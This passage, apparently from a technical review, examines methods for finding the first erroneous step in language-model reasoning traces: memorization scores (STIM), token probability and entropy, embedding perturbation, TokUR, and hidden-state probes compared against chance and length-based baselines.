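The chance hit rate of 13.2% at k = 1 corresponds to about eight candidates per step if one is wrong, or fifteen if two are. Some steps have fewer. One step in the prompt for GPT-4o, "The ninth element is 'orange'", has only three candidates ("ninth", "element" and "'orange'"), so every possible order gets a perfect score at k = 3. A person would have to read the whole sentence to judge any one of these words, which would take a couple of seconds.

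The choice of step also limits what the reader can find. Suppose VersaPRM finds the true first error in 70% of wrong solutions, and STIM's hit rate at k = 3 stays at 57% on those. The reader would then find the original error in about 40% of wrong solutions. In the 30% where VersaPRM picks the wrong step, the reader would be looking at the wrong sentence. Excluding solutions in which VersaPRM flagged no step removes the cases in which this method would fail completely.

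To work as a first pass, STIM would have to rank the tokens of a whole solution without help from VersaPRM. Li and colleagues don't report testing this. In such a test, many of the correct tokens ranked against the wrong ones would be in stock phrases that follow corpus frequencies closely.

The comparison also leaves out trivial rules, such as choosing only numbers. The prompt for GPT-4o contains a worked example in binary notation, "Rick killed 11 * 1111 = 12221 wolves today". Three of its nine candidates are numbers, and these include both wrong ones, "1111" and "12221", so a numbers-only rule would do well on it. STIM does much better on the two arithmetic tasks than on the other two, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that memorization plays a larger part in errors in complex reasoning. Alternatively, errors in arithmetic may be mostly in numbers, and STIM's scores may happen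 to be high on numbers. Comparing STIM with the numbers-only rule would help decide between these explanations.

A rule based on step position might have replaced VersaPRM on the counting task, because the model typically made its first mistake around the eighth step, with both common and rare inputs.

### On common inputs the relation reverses

Li and colleagues also compared steps from wrong solutions with the step that had the lowest VersaPRM score in each correct solution. With rare inputs, wrong steps had higher memorization scores, as the idea behind STIM predicts. With common inputs, correct steps had higher scores, plausibly because familiar patterns usually work on familiar problems.

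They give the averages for the 7B model:

| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs | 0.392 | 0.356 |
| Rare inputs | 0.443 | 0.468 |

The average score differs only slightly between correct and wrong steps, by 0.036 and 0.025, and differs more between input types. A correct step on a rare input averages 0.443, while a wrong step on a common input averages 0.356. Ranking steps from a mixture of problems by this score would therefore tend to put correct steps on rare inputs ahead of wrong steps on common ones. The average also varies by task. For the same model, it was 0.463 on word problems and 0.38 on capitalization, so a cutoff chosen for one task would flag too many or too few steps on another.

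These averages compare whole steps, while the filter ranks tokens within a step. Wrong tokens may still stand out within their own step on common inputs, even though the step as a whole has a low score. The published hit rates don't settle this because they combine common and rare inputs for each task, so the hits could all come from the rare ones.

The researchers knew which problems were rare variants because they had made them themselves. Someone checking a model's everyday work would have to decide which problems count as rare, and this can be unclear when, for example, a tax calculation has standard wording but unusual amounts. The checker could look up how often each problem's words and numbers occur in the corpus, as Li and colleagues did when they chose fruits, and use the score only when those words and numbers are rare. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule, and the right cutoff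 would probably vary between tasks.

Rarity is also confounded with difficulty. Converting the numbers in a word problem to binary makes the problem less common, but it also makes the arithmetic harder and can make the problem absurd, as when a shop sells CDs at "101000% off". Unfamiliarity alone therefore can't explain the large drop in accuracy on word problems. In capitalization, the supposedly rare variant was easier than the common one when the model wrote out its reasoning.

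### Whether memorization causes the errors

The paper's abstract describes local memorization as "leading to up to 67% of wrong tokens". The figure comes from word problems with common inputs, where the local score was the highest of the three scores for 67.3% of wrong tokens. With rare inputs, the share fell to 47.4%. For the 7B model, the shares were 57.1% with common inputs and 42.3% with rare ones.

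One of the three scores is the highest for every token, right or wrong, even if all three are low. A share of 67% would be evidence about errors if the share among correct tokens were clearly lower, but Li and colleagues give the breakdown only for wrong tokens. Showing that memorization causes errors would also require an intervention, such as training a model without the frequent phrase and checking whether the error disappears.

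The choice of corpus further weakens the causal reading. Li and colleagues counted their phrases in Dolma 1.7, which they describe as OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. *OLMoE* (2024), however, describes it as the corpus of the earlier OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers trained OLMo 2 on a different mixture of 3.9 trillion tokens, including 3.71 trillion from DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages. The parts taken from Dolma 1.7, such as Wikipedia and academic papers, make up less than 3% of the mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adds that the 13B model went through this mixture about 1.2 times.

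Walsh and colleagues then trained the model further on a smaller selection of text that included 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, much of it synthetic. This selection contained the training problems from GSM8K, and Li and colleagues used GSM8K's test problems for their word problems. Li and colleagues' counts therefore mostly left out the text containing the phrases most likely to have shaped the model's habits on these tasks.

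The mismatch may not matter much for common phrases, because both corpora are mainly web text and a phrase that is frequent in one is likely to be frequent in the other. It is more likely to affect rare phrases and phrases typical of synthetic mathematics problems. If it made the counts noisy, the true corpus might give better hit rates. But STIM beat chance with a largely wrong corpus, so its score may depend mainly on how common a phrase is in general, rather than on how often it appeared in this model's training data. The method would then be easier to apply to models with secret training data, but it would no longer measure memorization.

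Researchers can now repeat the experiment with better data. Li and colleagues used the search tool infini-gram, whose *API Endpoint* documentation now lists an index of about 4.6 trillion tokens made for OLMo 2 13B Instruct. Similar indexes exist for OLMo 2 32B and OLMoE.

A remaining problem is that these indexes store text as tokens of Llama 2, which splits numbers into single digits, while OLMo 2 divides text differently. A search for "appearing 5" may therefore also count "appearing 50" and "appearing 500", unless the code excludes them. This could change many of the counts on arithmetic tasks.

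### What the corpus lookups cost

STIM needs a searchable corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that takes 7 bytes per token. A computer with 128 processor cores built one for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, using 10 terabytes of disk. At the same rate, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 32 terabytes. Newer indexes are more compact. Infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* lists one that stores 9 terabytes of text from a July 2025 web crawl in about 4 terabytes. Anyone can query the existing indexes over the internet, so a user of OLMo 2 doesn't have to build one.

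The number of lookups is a bigger obstacle. With 20 candidates and five influential words, the long-range and mid-range scores need about 100 co-occurrence counts each, and the local score needs at least 20 phrase counts, for a total of roughly 220 lookups per token. *Infini-gram* counts a phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. If each lookup took 20 milliseconds and they ran one after another, a token would take 4.4 seconds and a 1,000-token solution would take 73 minutes. Co-occurrence counts may be slower. Running lookups in parallel would reduce the wait, but a person can read 1,000 tokens in a few minutes.

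STIM also requires extra computation from the model itself. LERG runs the model repeatedly on disturbed inputs, and the mid-range score requires a search for the shortest stretch of answer that still produces the token. Restricting STIM to a single step keeps the computation manageable, which is a practical reason for using VersaPRM to select the step first.

Most of the computation brings little benefit. In a comparison at k = 1, averaged over all tasks, the hit rate was 27.8% for the local score alone, 27.9% for the long-range score alone, and 28.9% for the maximum of the three scores. The local score doesn't need LERG and uses about a tenth of the lookups. The long-range score beat the maximum on formulas and counting. Taking the maximum mainly protects against choosing the wrong context for a task. Replacing LERG with another way of finding influential words also made little difference,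 though Li and colleagues tried that on only 20 examples per task.

Their tables compare STIM with chance, with its own components and with this alternative, but not with the probability of the written token. That probability would have been a strong baseline, because *Less is More* (2025) finds that reasoning errors tend to concentrate where the model spreads its probability over many tokens. STIM already collects the probabilities of all 20 candidates, so ranking the same tokens by lowest probability would have taken almost no extra computing. It is therefore unknown whether 220 corpus lookups per token improve on a probability that the model computes anyway.

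## Token probabilities and sensitivity to small disturbances

Li and colleagues' experiment did not include the probability of the written token as a baseline, although this is the internal signal that takes the least compute to obtain. Wen and colleagues tested three versions of it, along with two scores of their own, as ways to find the first wrong step. Their two scores measure how much a token's probability changes when the model is slightly disturbed.

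### Three scores from the same probabilities

Write x for the token the model wrote at some position and p(v) for the probability it gave each token v in its vocabulary. The three scores are:

- negative log-likelihood = −log p(x), which is high when the written token was improbable;
- entropy = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the vocabulary, which is high when the model spread its probability over many tokens;
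- margin = 1 − (p(x) − p(r)), where r is the most probable token other than x, which is high when r was close to x or ahead of it.

Here are the scores for four invented positions in the pencil problem, using natural logarithms.

| Token written | Its probability | Other tokens' probabilities | Negative log-likelihood | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "158", with a close rival | 0.55 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
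| "158", with no close rival | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "158", an improbable draw | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| "So", a harmless opening | 0.30 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.90 |

The scores differ most on the improbable draw. Entropy barely registers it, because entropy doesn't depend on which token the software picked. Such draws were very rare in Wen and colleagues' main experiments, which used a temperature of 0.2. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. At 0.2, the software would pick the token in the third row less than once in a million tries.

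All three scores miss an error to which the model gave a high probability. The last row shows another problem, since every score ranks a harmless "So" above the "158" that had an almost equally probable alternative.

### Why harmless words rank high

In one solution that Wen and colleagues examined, the least probable token was the word "we" at the start of a sentence. They often found low probabilities for the dollar sign that opens an equation, too. Choices of wording can also lower a token's probability. *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, a 2025 paper on training models to reason, gives the example of "company" and "company's". A model that splits its probability between them has high entropy, but the choice hardly affects the reasoning. The paper therefore tests candidate positions by swapping the token and letting the model continue, which takes far more computation than measuring entropy.

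Other high-entropy tokens do affect the reasoning without being mistakes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (*Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, 2025) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Of more than a million tokens, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The researchers call these forking tokens because the choice of token can send the reasoning in different directions.

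They tested this by changing the temperature separately for tokens above and below 0.672. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it worked far better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. Some uncertainty at a fork therefore seems to help the model reach the right answer, which makes that uncertainty a poor sign of an error.

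The tokens with the lowest average entropy included parts of mathematical expressions, where an arithmetic error would appear. If a fifth of the tokens in a 1,000-token trace have an entropy above 0.672, a reader who checks only the three or five highest-entropy tokens will see a wrong number only if it ranks above nearly all of those 200.

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) disputes how many of these tokens are real forks. Fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens in its analysis helped plan the solution, and many of the others may reflect only variation in phrasing or calculation. The dispute matters little for a filter, because neither a change of plan nor a choice of phrase is an error. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a few Qwen3-8B traces in which steps with unusually high entropy did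 not clearly separate right answers from wrong ones. Words such as "But" and "Wait" seemed, if anything, more common in the correct traces. A model that writes "Wait" may be about to correct an error, in which case the filter would flag a point after the mistake.

Token probabilities are also hard to compare between early and late steps. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) measured the average gap between confidence scores based on token probabilities and actual accuracy. This calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Poor calibration alone doesn't harm a ranking, but if confidence is too high at late steps, errors there will rank below harmless early tokens.

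### Adding noise to the input

Wen and colleagues wanted a score that depends less on how common a word is. They start with a finished response and add small random noise to the embeddings of the question and the response. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token before the model's first layer processes it. They then run the model on the disturbed embeddings and record the new log probability of each token it had written. After 20 such runs, the score of a token is the variance of its log probability:

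score(xₜ) = Var[log p(xₜ | H + noise)]

Here xₜ is the written token and H contains the embeddings of all the tokens before it. The text never changes, so each run gives a new value for every token in the response.

Suppose four runs give "158" log probabilities of −0.40, −0.60, −0.90 and −1.10, while "So" gets −1.19, −1.19, −1.20 and −1.22. The variance is 0.0725 for "158" and 0.00015 for "So". Ranking by variance therefore puts the wrong number far above the harmless opening, although the model gave the number a higher probability.

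Their second method, adversarial perturbation, uses one deliberately harmful disturbance in place of 20 random ones. Wen and colleagues compute the gradient of the response's total log probability, which shows for each number in the embeddings whether increasing it would raise or lower that total. They then move every number by the same tiny amount, α, in the direction that lowers it:

Ĥ = H − α · sign(∇ Σ log p(xᵢ | H))

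score(xₜ) = log p(xₜ | H) − log p(xₜ | Ĥ)

If the log probability of "158" falls from −0.60 to −1.50, its score is 0.90. The default α is 0.0001. The paper gives the default standard deviation of the random noise as 0.0001 in one place and 0.001 in another. Wen and colleagues found that the exact size made little difference within a reasonable range, though they checked this on only one set of logic problems.

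### The argument about rival tokens

Wen and colleagues argue that a sensitive token is one the model nearly replaced with another. Let δ be the gradient of the written token's log probability. For small disturbances, the random score is approximately σ²‖δ‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. If the adversarial step were computed for each token separately, its score would be approximately α‖δ‖₁, where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in δ. Both scores therefore measure how steep the log probability is.

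Probabilities add up to 1, so a small disturbance that makes the written token less probable must make at least one other token more probable. Wen and colleagues call that token the rival. Let g be the written token's log probability minus the rival's. The model is on the boundary between the two when g is 0. If g changes roughly linearly, then

distance to the boundary ≈ |g| / ‖δ − δ*‖ ≤ |g| / ‖δ‖

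where δ* is the gradient of the rival's log probability. The inequality holds because the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. A steep gradient therefore means that the boundary is close, as long as |g| is not large.

In one logic puzzle about who was lying, the model wrote "Vernell is telling the truth" when its earlier reasoning implied that Vernell was lying. Before the disturbance, "lying" and "actually" were about equally likely alternatives to "telling". Afterward, only "lying" had become much more likely. The original probabilities alone could not have shown that "lying" was the more serious alternative.

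The argument depends heavily on the assumption that |g| stays below the same limit for every token. |g| is 0.32 for probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 but 9.2 for 0.98 and 0.0001, so with the same gradient, the boundary can be 29 times as far away in the second case.

Sensitivity also depends on probability more than the argument suggests. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores, z, and standard calculus gives

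δ = Σ p(v) · (∇z(xₜ) − ∇z(v)), summed over all tokens v other than xₜ

The weights p(v) add up to 1 minus the probability of the written token. They total 0.45 for the "158" with a close rival but only 0.02 for the confident one. Unless the differences in brackets are much larger for the confident error, its gradient will be small and adding noise will not reveal it either. The formula may also explain why harmless openings score low. The context probably affects "So" and "Then" in similar ways, so their differences in brackets are small even though the weights are large.

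In practice, the adversarial method uses a single gradient for the whole response, so a token's score is at most α‖δ‖₁ and can be negative if the disturbance makes that token more probable. The theory therefore fits the random method better, although the adversarial method usually did better in the experiments.

### Adding noise to the weights

A related method, TokUR, disturbs the model itself. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, add a small amount of structured noise to the weights of the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each noisy copy of the model gives its own probabilities for the next token. Zhang and colleagues compute three quantities from them:

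- total uncertainty is the entropy of the copies' averaged probabilities;
- aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the copies' separate entropies;
- epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part, and it is high when the copies disagree.

Suppose one copy gives "158" a probability of 0.9 and "168" a probability of 0.1, while another copy gives the reverse. The average probability is 0.5 for each number, so total uncertainty is 0.69. Each copy has an entropy of 0.33, which leaves 0.37 as epistemic uncertainty. If both copies gave "So" and "Then" a probability of 0.5 each, the total would again be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty could separate disagreement about the answer from a choice between interchangeable words.

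Zhang and colleagues designed TokUR to score whole responses by summing their tokens' values. Wen and colleagues instead ranked single tokens, using TokUR's epistemic score and two noisy copies after finding that these settings worked best for their purpose.

### Results on wrong answers

The main experiments used small open models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and OpenMath2, a version of Llama trained for mathematics. The models answered competition problems from the MATH dataset, and all except OpenMath2 also answered logic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Wen and colleagues kept only wrong answers, 300 from MATH and 500 from BIG-Bench Hard. A ranking succeeded if any of its top tokens fell in the step that GPT-5.2 had marked as the first wrong one.

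These are the success rates for the top three tokens on MATH:

| | Llama | OpenMath2 | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 37% | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Entropy | 38% | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Margin | 37% | 38% | 27% | 42% |
| TokUR | 41% | 41% | 29% | 36% |
| Random perturbation | 48% | 43% | 35% | 50% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 54% | 50% | 40% | 46% |

On the logic problems, adversarial perturbation scored 38% for Llama, 37% for Qwen and 43% for Mistral, while negative log-likelihood scored 29%, 23% and 25%. TokUR clearly beat negative log-likelihood for Mistral but tied with it for Llama.

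The advantage was smaller for Qwen on MATH. At the top five tokens, adversarial perturbation scored 49% and negative log-likelihood 45%, a gap that could easily be noise. Wen and colleagues suggest that Qwen varies its wording and its approach to a problem more than the other models do. Longer responses may be another reason, since they lower the success rate for a fixed number of tokens. At the top 1% of tokens, adversarial perturbation scored 61% for Qwen, close to the 65% for Llama.

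In the test of larger models, adversarial perturbation still led for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, with 47% against 32% at the top three. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the figures were 37% and 34%. The test had 60 wrong answers per model, too few to show whether the advantage shrinks as models improve.

Both methods are fast. For Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia GH200 processor, random perturbation added about 0.90 seconds per response and adversarial perturbation about 0.28 seconds. The adversarial method also needed about 3 GB of extra memory for the gradient. Time and memory would grow with trace length, and current reasoning traces can be many times longer than these responses.

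### What random picks would have scored

All the methods ranked the same responses, so the 17-point lead of adversarial perturbation over negative log-likelihood for Llama doesn't depend on chance. Whether either method is much use to a reader does depend on it. Calculating chance requires the share of tokens in the wrong step, which the results tables omit, but the formula for a span of tokens gives a range:

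| Share of tokens in the wrong step | Chance at top 3 | Chance at top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 25% | 58% | 76% |

For Llama on MATH, negative log-likelihood scored 37% at the top three and 50% at the top five, and adversarial perturbation scored 54% and 63%. If the wrong step takes up 10% of the tokens, adversarial perturbation does twice as well as chance at the top three. If the step takes up 15%, negative log-likelihood is no better than chance. If it takes up 20%, adversarial perturbation is slightly above chance at the top three and slightly below it at the top five.

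The likely length of Llama's responses helps narrow down which row applies. The top 1% of tokens and the top five gave almost the same success rates, so a typical response probably had around 500 tokens. The four lower rows then correspond to wrong steps of 50, 75, 100 and 125 tokens. A sentence with one equation might take 30 to 70 tokens, which would put the chance rate for the top three tokens between 17% and 36%. Adversarial perturbation would be well above that, while the simpler scores might be barely above it. If GPT-5.2 often marked whole paragraphs, the chance rate would be higher and both would look worse against it. The shares also vary between responses, so the true chance rate is a little lower than the rate calculated from the average share.

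### Whole sentences and their length

Wen and colleagues also ranked sentences by score. For Llama on MATH, the sentence with the highest adversarial score was the first wrong one in 35% of cases, and the top three included it in 67%. The top-ranked sentence was the first wrong one in 32% of cases with random perturbation and 26% with TokenSAR, the best earlier method, which gives more weight to the probabilities of tokens that matter to the meaning. With a method that compares many sampled solutions, the figure was only 20%. Once the samples diverge at a difficult step, the sentences after it differ even more, so the highest scores tend to come after the original error.

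If a response had ten sentences and one was wrong, one random pick would find it 10% of the time and three would find it 30% of the time, so the adversarial ranking would be far above chance. But the method adds up token scores, which favors long sentences. For example, a harmless sentence of 40 tokens that each score 0.02 gets 0.80. An eight-token sentence with a wrong number gets 0.64 if the number scores 0.50 and the other seven tokens score 0.02 each, so the harmless sentence ranks first.

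Long sentences may also contain more of the errors, and if so, the same bias would raise the success rate. Length may account for a good part of the 35%, and there is no longest-sentence baseline to rule this out. Scoring each sentence by its highest token value would reduce the bias but not remove it, because a long sentence has more chances to contain a high value.

### Errors the model repeats with confidence

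Even the best method missed the wrong step in nearly half of Llama's wrong MATH answers when the reader checked three tokens. After examining failures, Wen and colleagues suggest that the model was sometimes highly confident in the error. In other cases, something else in the response scored higher. One Qwen solution established that a tractor was the second-oldest of five vehicles but later listed it as the second-newest. The first token of the wrong "Tractor" scored higher than its neighbors but lower than harmless words such as "overall" and "what".

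Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further random samples all had the same meaning as that answer. On short science questions, self-consistent errors were much harder to detect from token probabilities than other errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.63 for self-consistent errors and 0.82 for the others. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.46 and 0.66, so token probabilities were slightly worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors.

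Sampling more answers didn't solve the problem. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups, fell from 0.88 to 0.46 for the same Llama model. This is almost inevitable, because the entropy is the same whether a model repeats a right answer 16 times or a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors were the kind these signals miss. These experiments used factual questions without long reasoning traces, but a similar pattern appears in mathematics. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 MATH problems. The less often the model solved a problem, the lower the entropy of its wrong answers tended to be. A filter based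 on entropy would therefore work worst on the problems the model most often gets wrong.

Perturbation has the same weakness with false facts. Wen and colleagues measured how well their scores separated false statements from true ones in biographies of well-known people. For Llama, adversarial perturbation had an AUROC of 0.67, slightly better than negative log-likelihood at 0.63. It was worse than negative log-likelihood for Qwen (0.55 against 0.64) and Mistral (0.57 against 0.67). Comparing many samples was the best method for all three models. In one biography, a model correctly described Billy Snedden as an Australian politician but wrongly wrote that he was born in Melbourne. Wen and colleagues suggest that the association between Australian politicians and Melbourne is strong enough to persist despite the noise.

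### Peaks in correct answers

Ding and colleagues collected correct and wrong answers to MATH problems from a model. In 88% of the cases where the model had produced both for the same problem, the wrong answers had higher average entropy. But peaks were common in both groups. The highest entropy in a response averaged 3.79 for wrong answers and 3.15 for correct ones. This peak value identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the average entropy. A token ranking relies on the peaks even though they are less informative, because the average can't be used to locate an error within a response.

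Entropy peaks may still be useful for deciding where a model should try again. Ding and colleagues' method, REWIND, finds the highest peak, looks back up to five tokens for the sharpest rise, moves to the nearest earlier punctuation mark or similar boundary and has the model rewrite everything after it. On MATH, accuracy was 77.6% with REWIND and 72.6% with rewriting from random places. In each round, REWIND added one guided attempt to the ten random ones, so part of the gain could come from the extra attempt. REWIND can also tolerate false alarms because a separate rule decides whether to keep the new text, whereas every false alarm takes up a human reader's time. *MedEvo* (2026) uses entropy to choose which steps of a medical trace an auditing model examines first.

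*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added the entropy at each token to a measure of how much the probabilities changed from the previous token. The highest value of this sum in a response, its peak, predicted wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. The position of the peak may also help to interpret it. Late peaks came before a wrong answer more often than early peaks of similar height, which were often followed by a recovery and a correct answer.

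This suggests giving more weight to late peaks when choosing which responses to check, but a late peak may be far from the original mistake. In the pencil example, the probabilities might change abruptly at the fraction in step 3, two steps after the wrong product. Chen and colleagues limited their main experiments to 128 tokens per response, so a late peak in their results may correspond to one in the opening paragraphs of a modern reasoning trace.

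### Failures that begin early

Some wrong answers may be easiest to recognize from the beginning of the trace. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) computed entropy, margin and three similar signals over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each response. They trained a simple classifier on the averages and maximums of these signals to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, and compared it with a classifier that used the whole trace.

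Thoria and colleagues tested 23 combinations of a model and a set of problems, and in 14 of them the best early window gave a better prediction than the full trace. They interpret this as committed failure, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and later tokens add noise to the prediction. In the other nine combinations, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full trace was generally at least as informative. If committed failures are common, a token filter should favor the early part of the trace, because a model that has settled on a wrong approach may assign high probability to every later step.

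The evidence for this is weaker than the count of 14 makes it seem. The pooled gain from stopping early was only 0.013 in the area under the precision-recall curve (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). Thoria and colleagues also chose the best of several windows for each combination, and the best of several noisy results will often beat the full trace by luck. They report a positive gain in all 14 committed cases, but the definition of a committed case required one.

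Averaging could produce the same pattern without any early commitment. Suppose the entropy is unusually high in the first 400 tokens of a wrong answer and normal in the next 4,000. Averaging over the whole trace will dilute the early rise, even if the later tokens contain some further sign of the error. Training a classifier on the early and late averages as separate inputs could test whether the later tokens add any information.

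## Probes on hidden states against a rule based on length

A model computes a token's probability from hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers in each layer. Some of these numbers may reflect errors that the probability doesn't, and probes can test whether they do.

### How researchers train a probe

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a very simple recipe. A model solves 100 competition problems. For each solution, the researchers save the hidden state at the last token, h, and label it 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. They then fit a logistic regression:

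p(wrong | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights to separate wrong solutions from right ones as well as possible, with a penalty on large weights because there are many more weights than examples. They repeat this for each candidate layer and keep the one that works best on problems left out of the fitting.

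In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used finer labels. They cut long traces into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark those answers right or wrong, and trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of each chunk. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH problems reached an AUROC of 0.84 on new MATH problems, while a probe trained on logic puzzles reached 0.74. A probe like this could narrow a search for errors to the text between the last right answer and the first wrong one. The researchers used theirs to stop the model once it had probably found the answer, which cut token use by up to 24%.

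### Why predicting failure doesn't locate the error

The final answer gives one label for the whole trace. In the pencil example, all four steps would get the label "wrong", including the correct subtraction and division. A probe trained on such labels at every step learns to estimate how likely the trace is to fail, given the text so far.

That estimate can be high before the model has made any mistake, because the problem is hard. It can also rise only after a mistake. Suppose the probe gives the four steps failure probabilities of 0.60, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. The wrong product is in step 1, but the largest jump is at step 3, where the fraction of a pencil appears, and the highest score is at step 4.

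Subhnil and colleagues have run the most thorough test so far of probes meant to find the faulty step, using labels from repeated continuations.

### Three ways for a trace to fail

Subhnil and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, an open reasoning model, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. Each version generated 144,000 traces. The final answer was wrong in 20% of the 4B traces and 17% of the 8B traces. The researchers divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens, so each step is a long passage rather than a sentence.

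They labeled the wrong traces by resampling, with 8 or 16 continuations from each cut. The cuts came before the first step, after steps 1 and 2, and after every second step from there on. Because a model can make a mistake and later correct it, the share of correct continuations can fall to zero and rise again. The researchers therefore used the best share from a given step onward:

V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

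Vₜ is the share of correct continuations after step t, and T is the last step. The trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V* is 0.1 or less. Here is an invented ten-step trace with eight continuations from each cut.

| Cut after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Best share from here on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

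The decisive step is step 8, or possibly step 7, since there was no cut between them. Step 4 isn't decisive because the model could still recover after step 6. Some earlier work instead picks the first step with the lowest share, which here would be step 4. In the real traces, the two rules chose the same step in only 15.4% of cases at 4B and 12.5% at 8B.

The same calculation sorts wrong traces into three types.

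| Type | Name in the paper | Best share | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recoverable | Capability gap | 0.1 or less from the start | 56% | 53% |
| Lost at one step | PIT | Above 0.1 at first, then 0.1 or less | 39% | 38% |
| Recoverable throughout | Near miss | Above 0.1 to the end | 5% | 9% |

By this definition, about 60% of wrong traces have no decisive step for a filter to find. A trace that was never recoverable may contain many wrong steps, but the model almost never solved the problem even from a fresh start.

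The decisive step does not have to contain the original mistake. In the pencil example, 2 of 20 continuations recovered after the wrong product. That share is exactly 0.1, so step 1 is decisive. If 3 of 20 had recovered, step 2 would have been decisive, even though its subtraction is correct.

Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, instead sorted failures by what fixed them. They used 1,423 problems that a model had failed at least once. Trying again was enough for 43% of the problems, a small intervention during the attempt worked better than trying again for another 37%, and nothing they tried worked for the remaining 20%. This sorting doesn't separate traces that became unrecoverable at one step from traces that stayed recoverable, because a new attempt can solve the problem in both cases.

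### What the probe detects, and what it misses

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a probe on final answers. It predicted whether a trace was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. They compared it with a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences, the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. The text classifier reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

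The probe's lead is real but smaller than the 0.05 minimum set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the eleven text features raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain information that those features miss. A better text classifier might capture some of it.

The probe missed most of the failures that a person could trace to one step. At 8B, it rated 81% of these traces at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 80% of traces that were never recoverable and 47% of traces that stayed recoverable. At 4B, the figures were 71%, 72% and 49%. If a detector like this chose which traces a person should read, the person would never see most of the traces lost at one step.

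The 0.5 cutoff explains part of these high miss rates. More than 80% of all traces were right, so a well-calibrated probe will give most traces, including many wrong ones, a probability of being correct above 0.5. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors and raise more false alarms, but it wouldn't remove the difference between the types. In random pairs of one trace lost at one step and one that stayed recoverable, the 8B probe gave the trace lost at one step the higher probability 76% of the time. A plausible reason is that a model's hidden states are much alike whether it has settled on a wrong answer or a right one.

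Another probe, trained partly on the continuation shares, ranked the two types the other way, giving the trace lost at one step the higher score only 40% of the time. The labels may not fully explain this difference, because the probes also differed in training schedule, in how they weighted the steps and in whether they could use later steps.

A separate classifier, which works only on traces already known to be wrong, could help a reader decide whether there is a decisive step to look for. It used transcoder activations, a sparse description of the computation in six layers, to distinguish problems that were never recoverable from problems lost at one step. Its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.72, against 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states. For the 4B model, it was 0.67 against 0.62.

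### Choosing a step from length alone

Because decisive steps tend to come late, Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores everything except the number of steps, L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the decisive step. This target is generous, because each step has at least 400 tokens and the five-step window therefore covers at least 2,000. In a 20-step trace, a random pick would hit about a quarter of the time. The rule's value of f was chosen on other problems to get as many hits as possible. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace.

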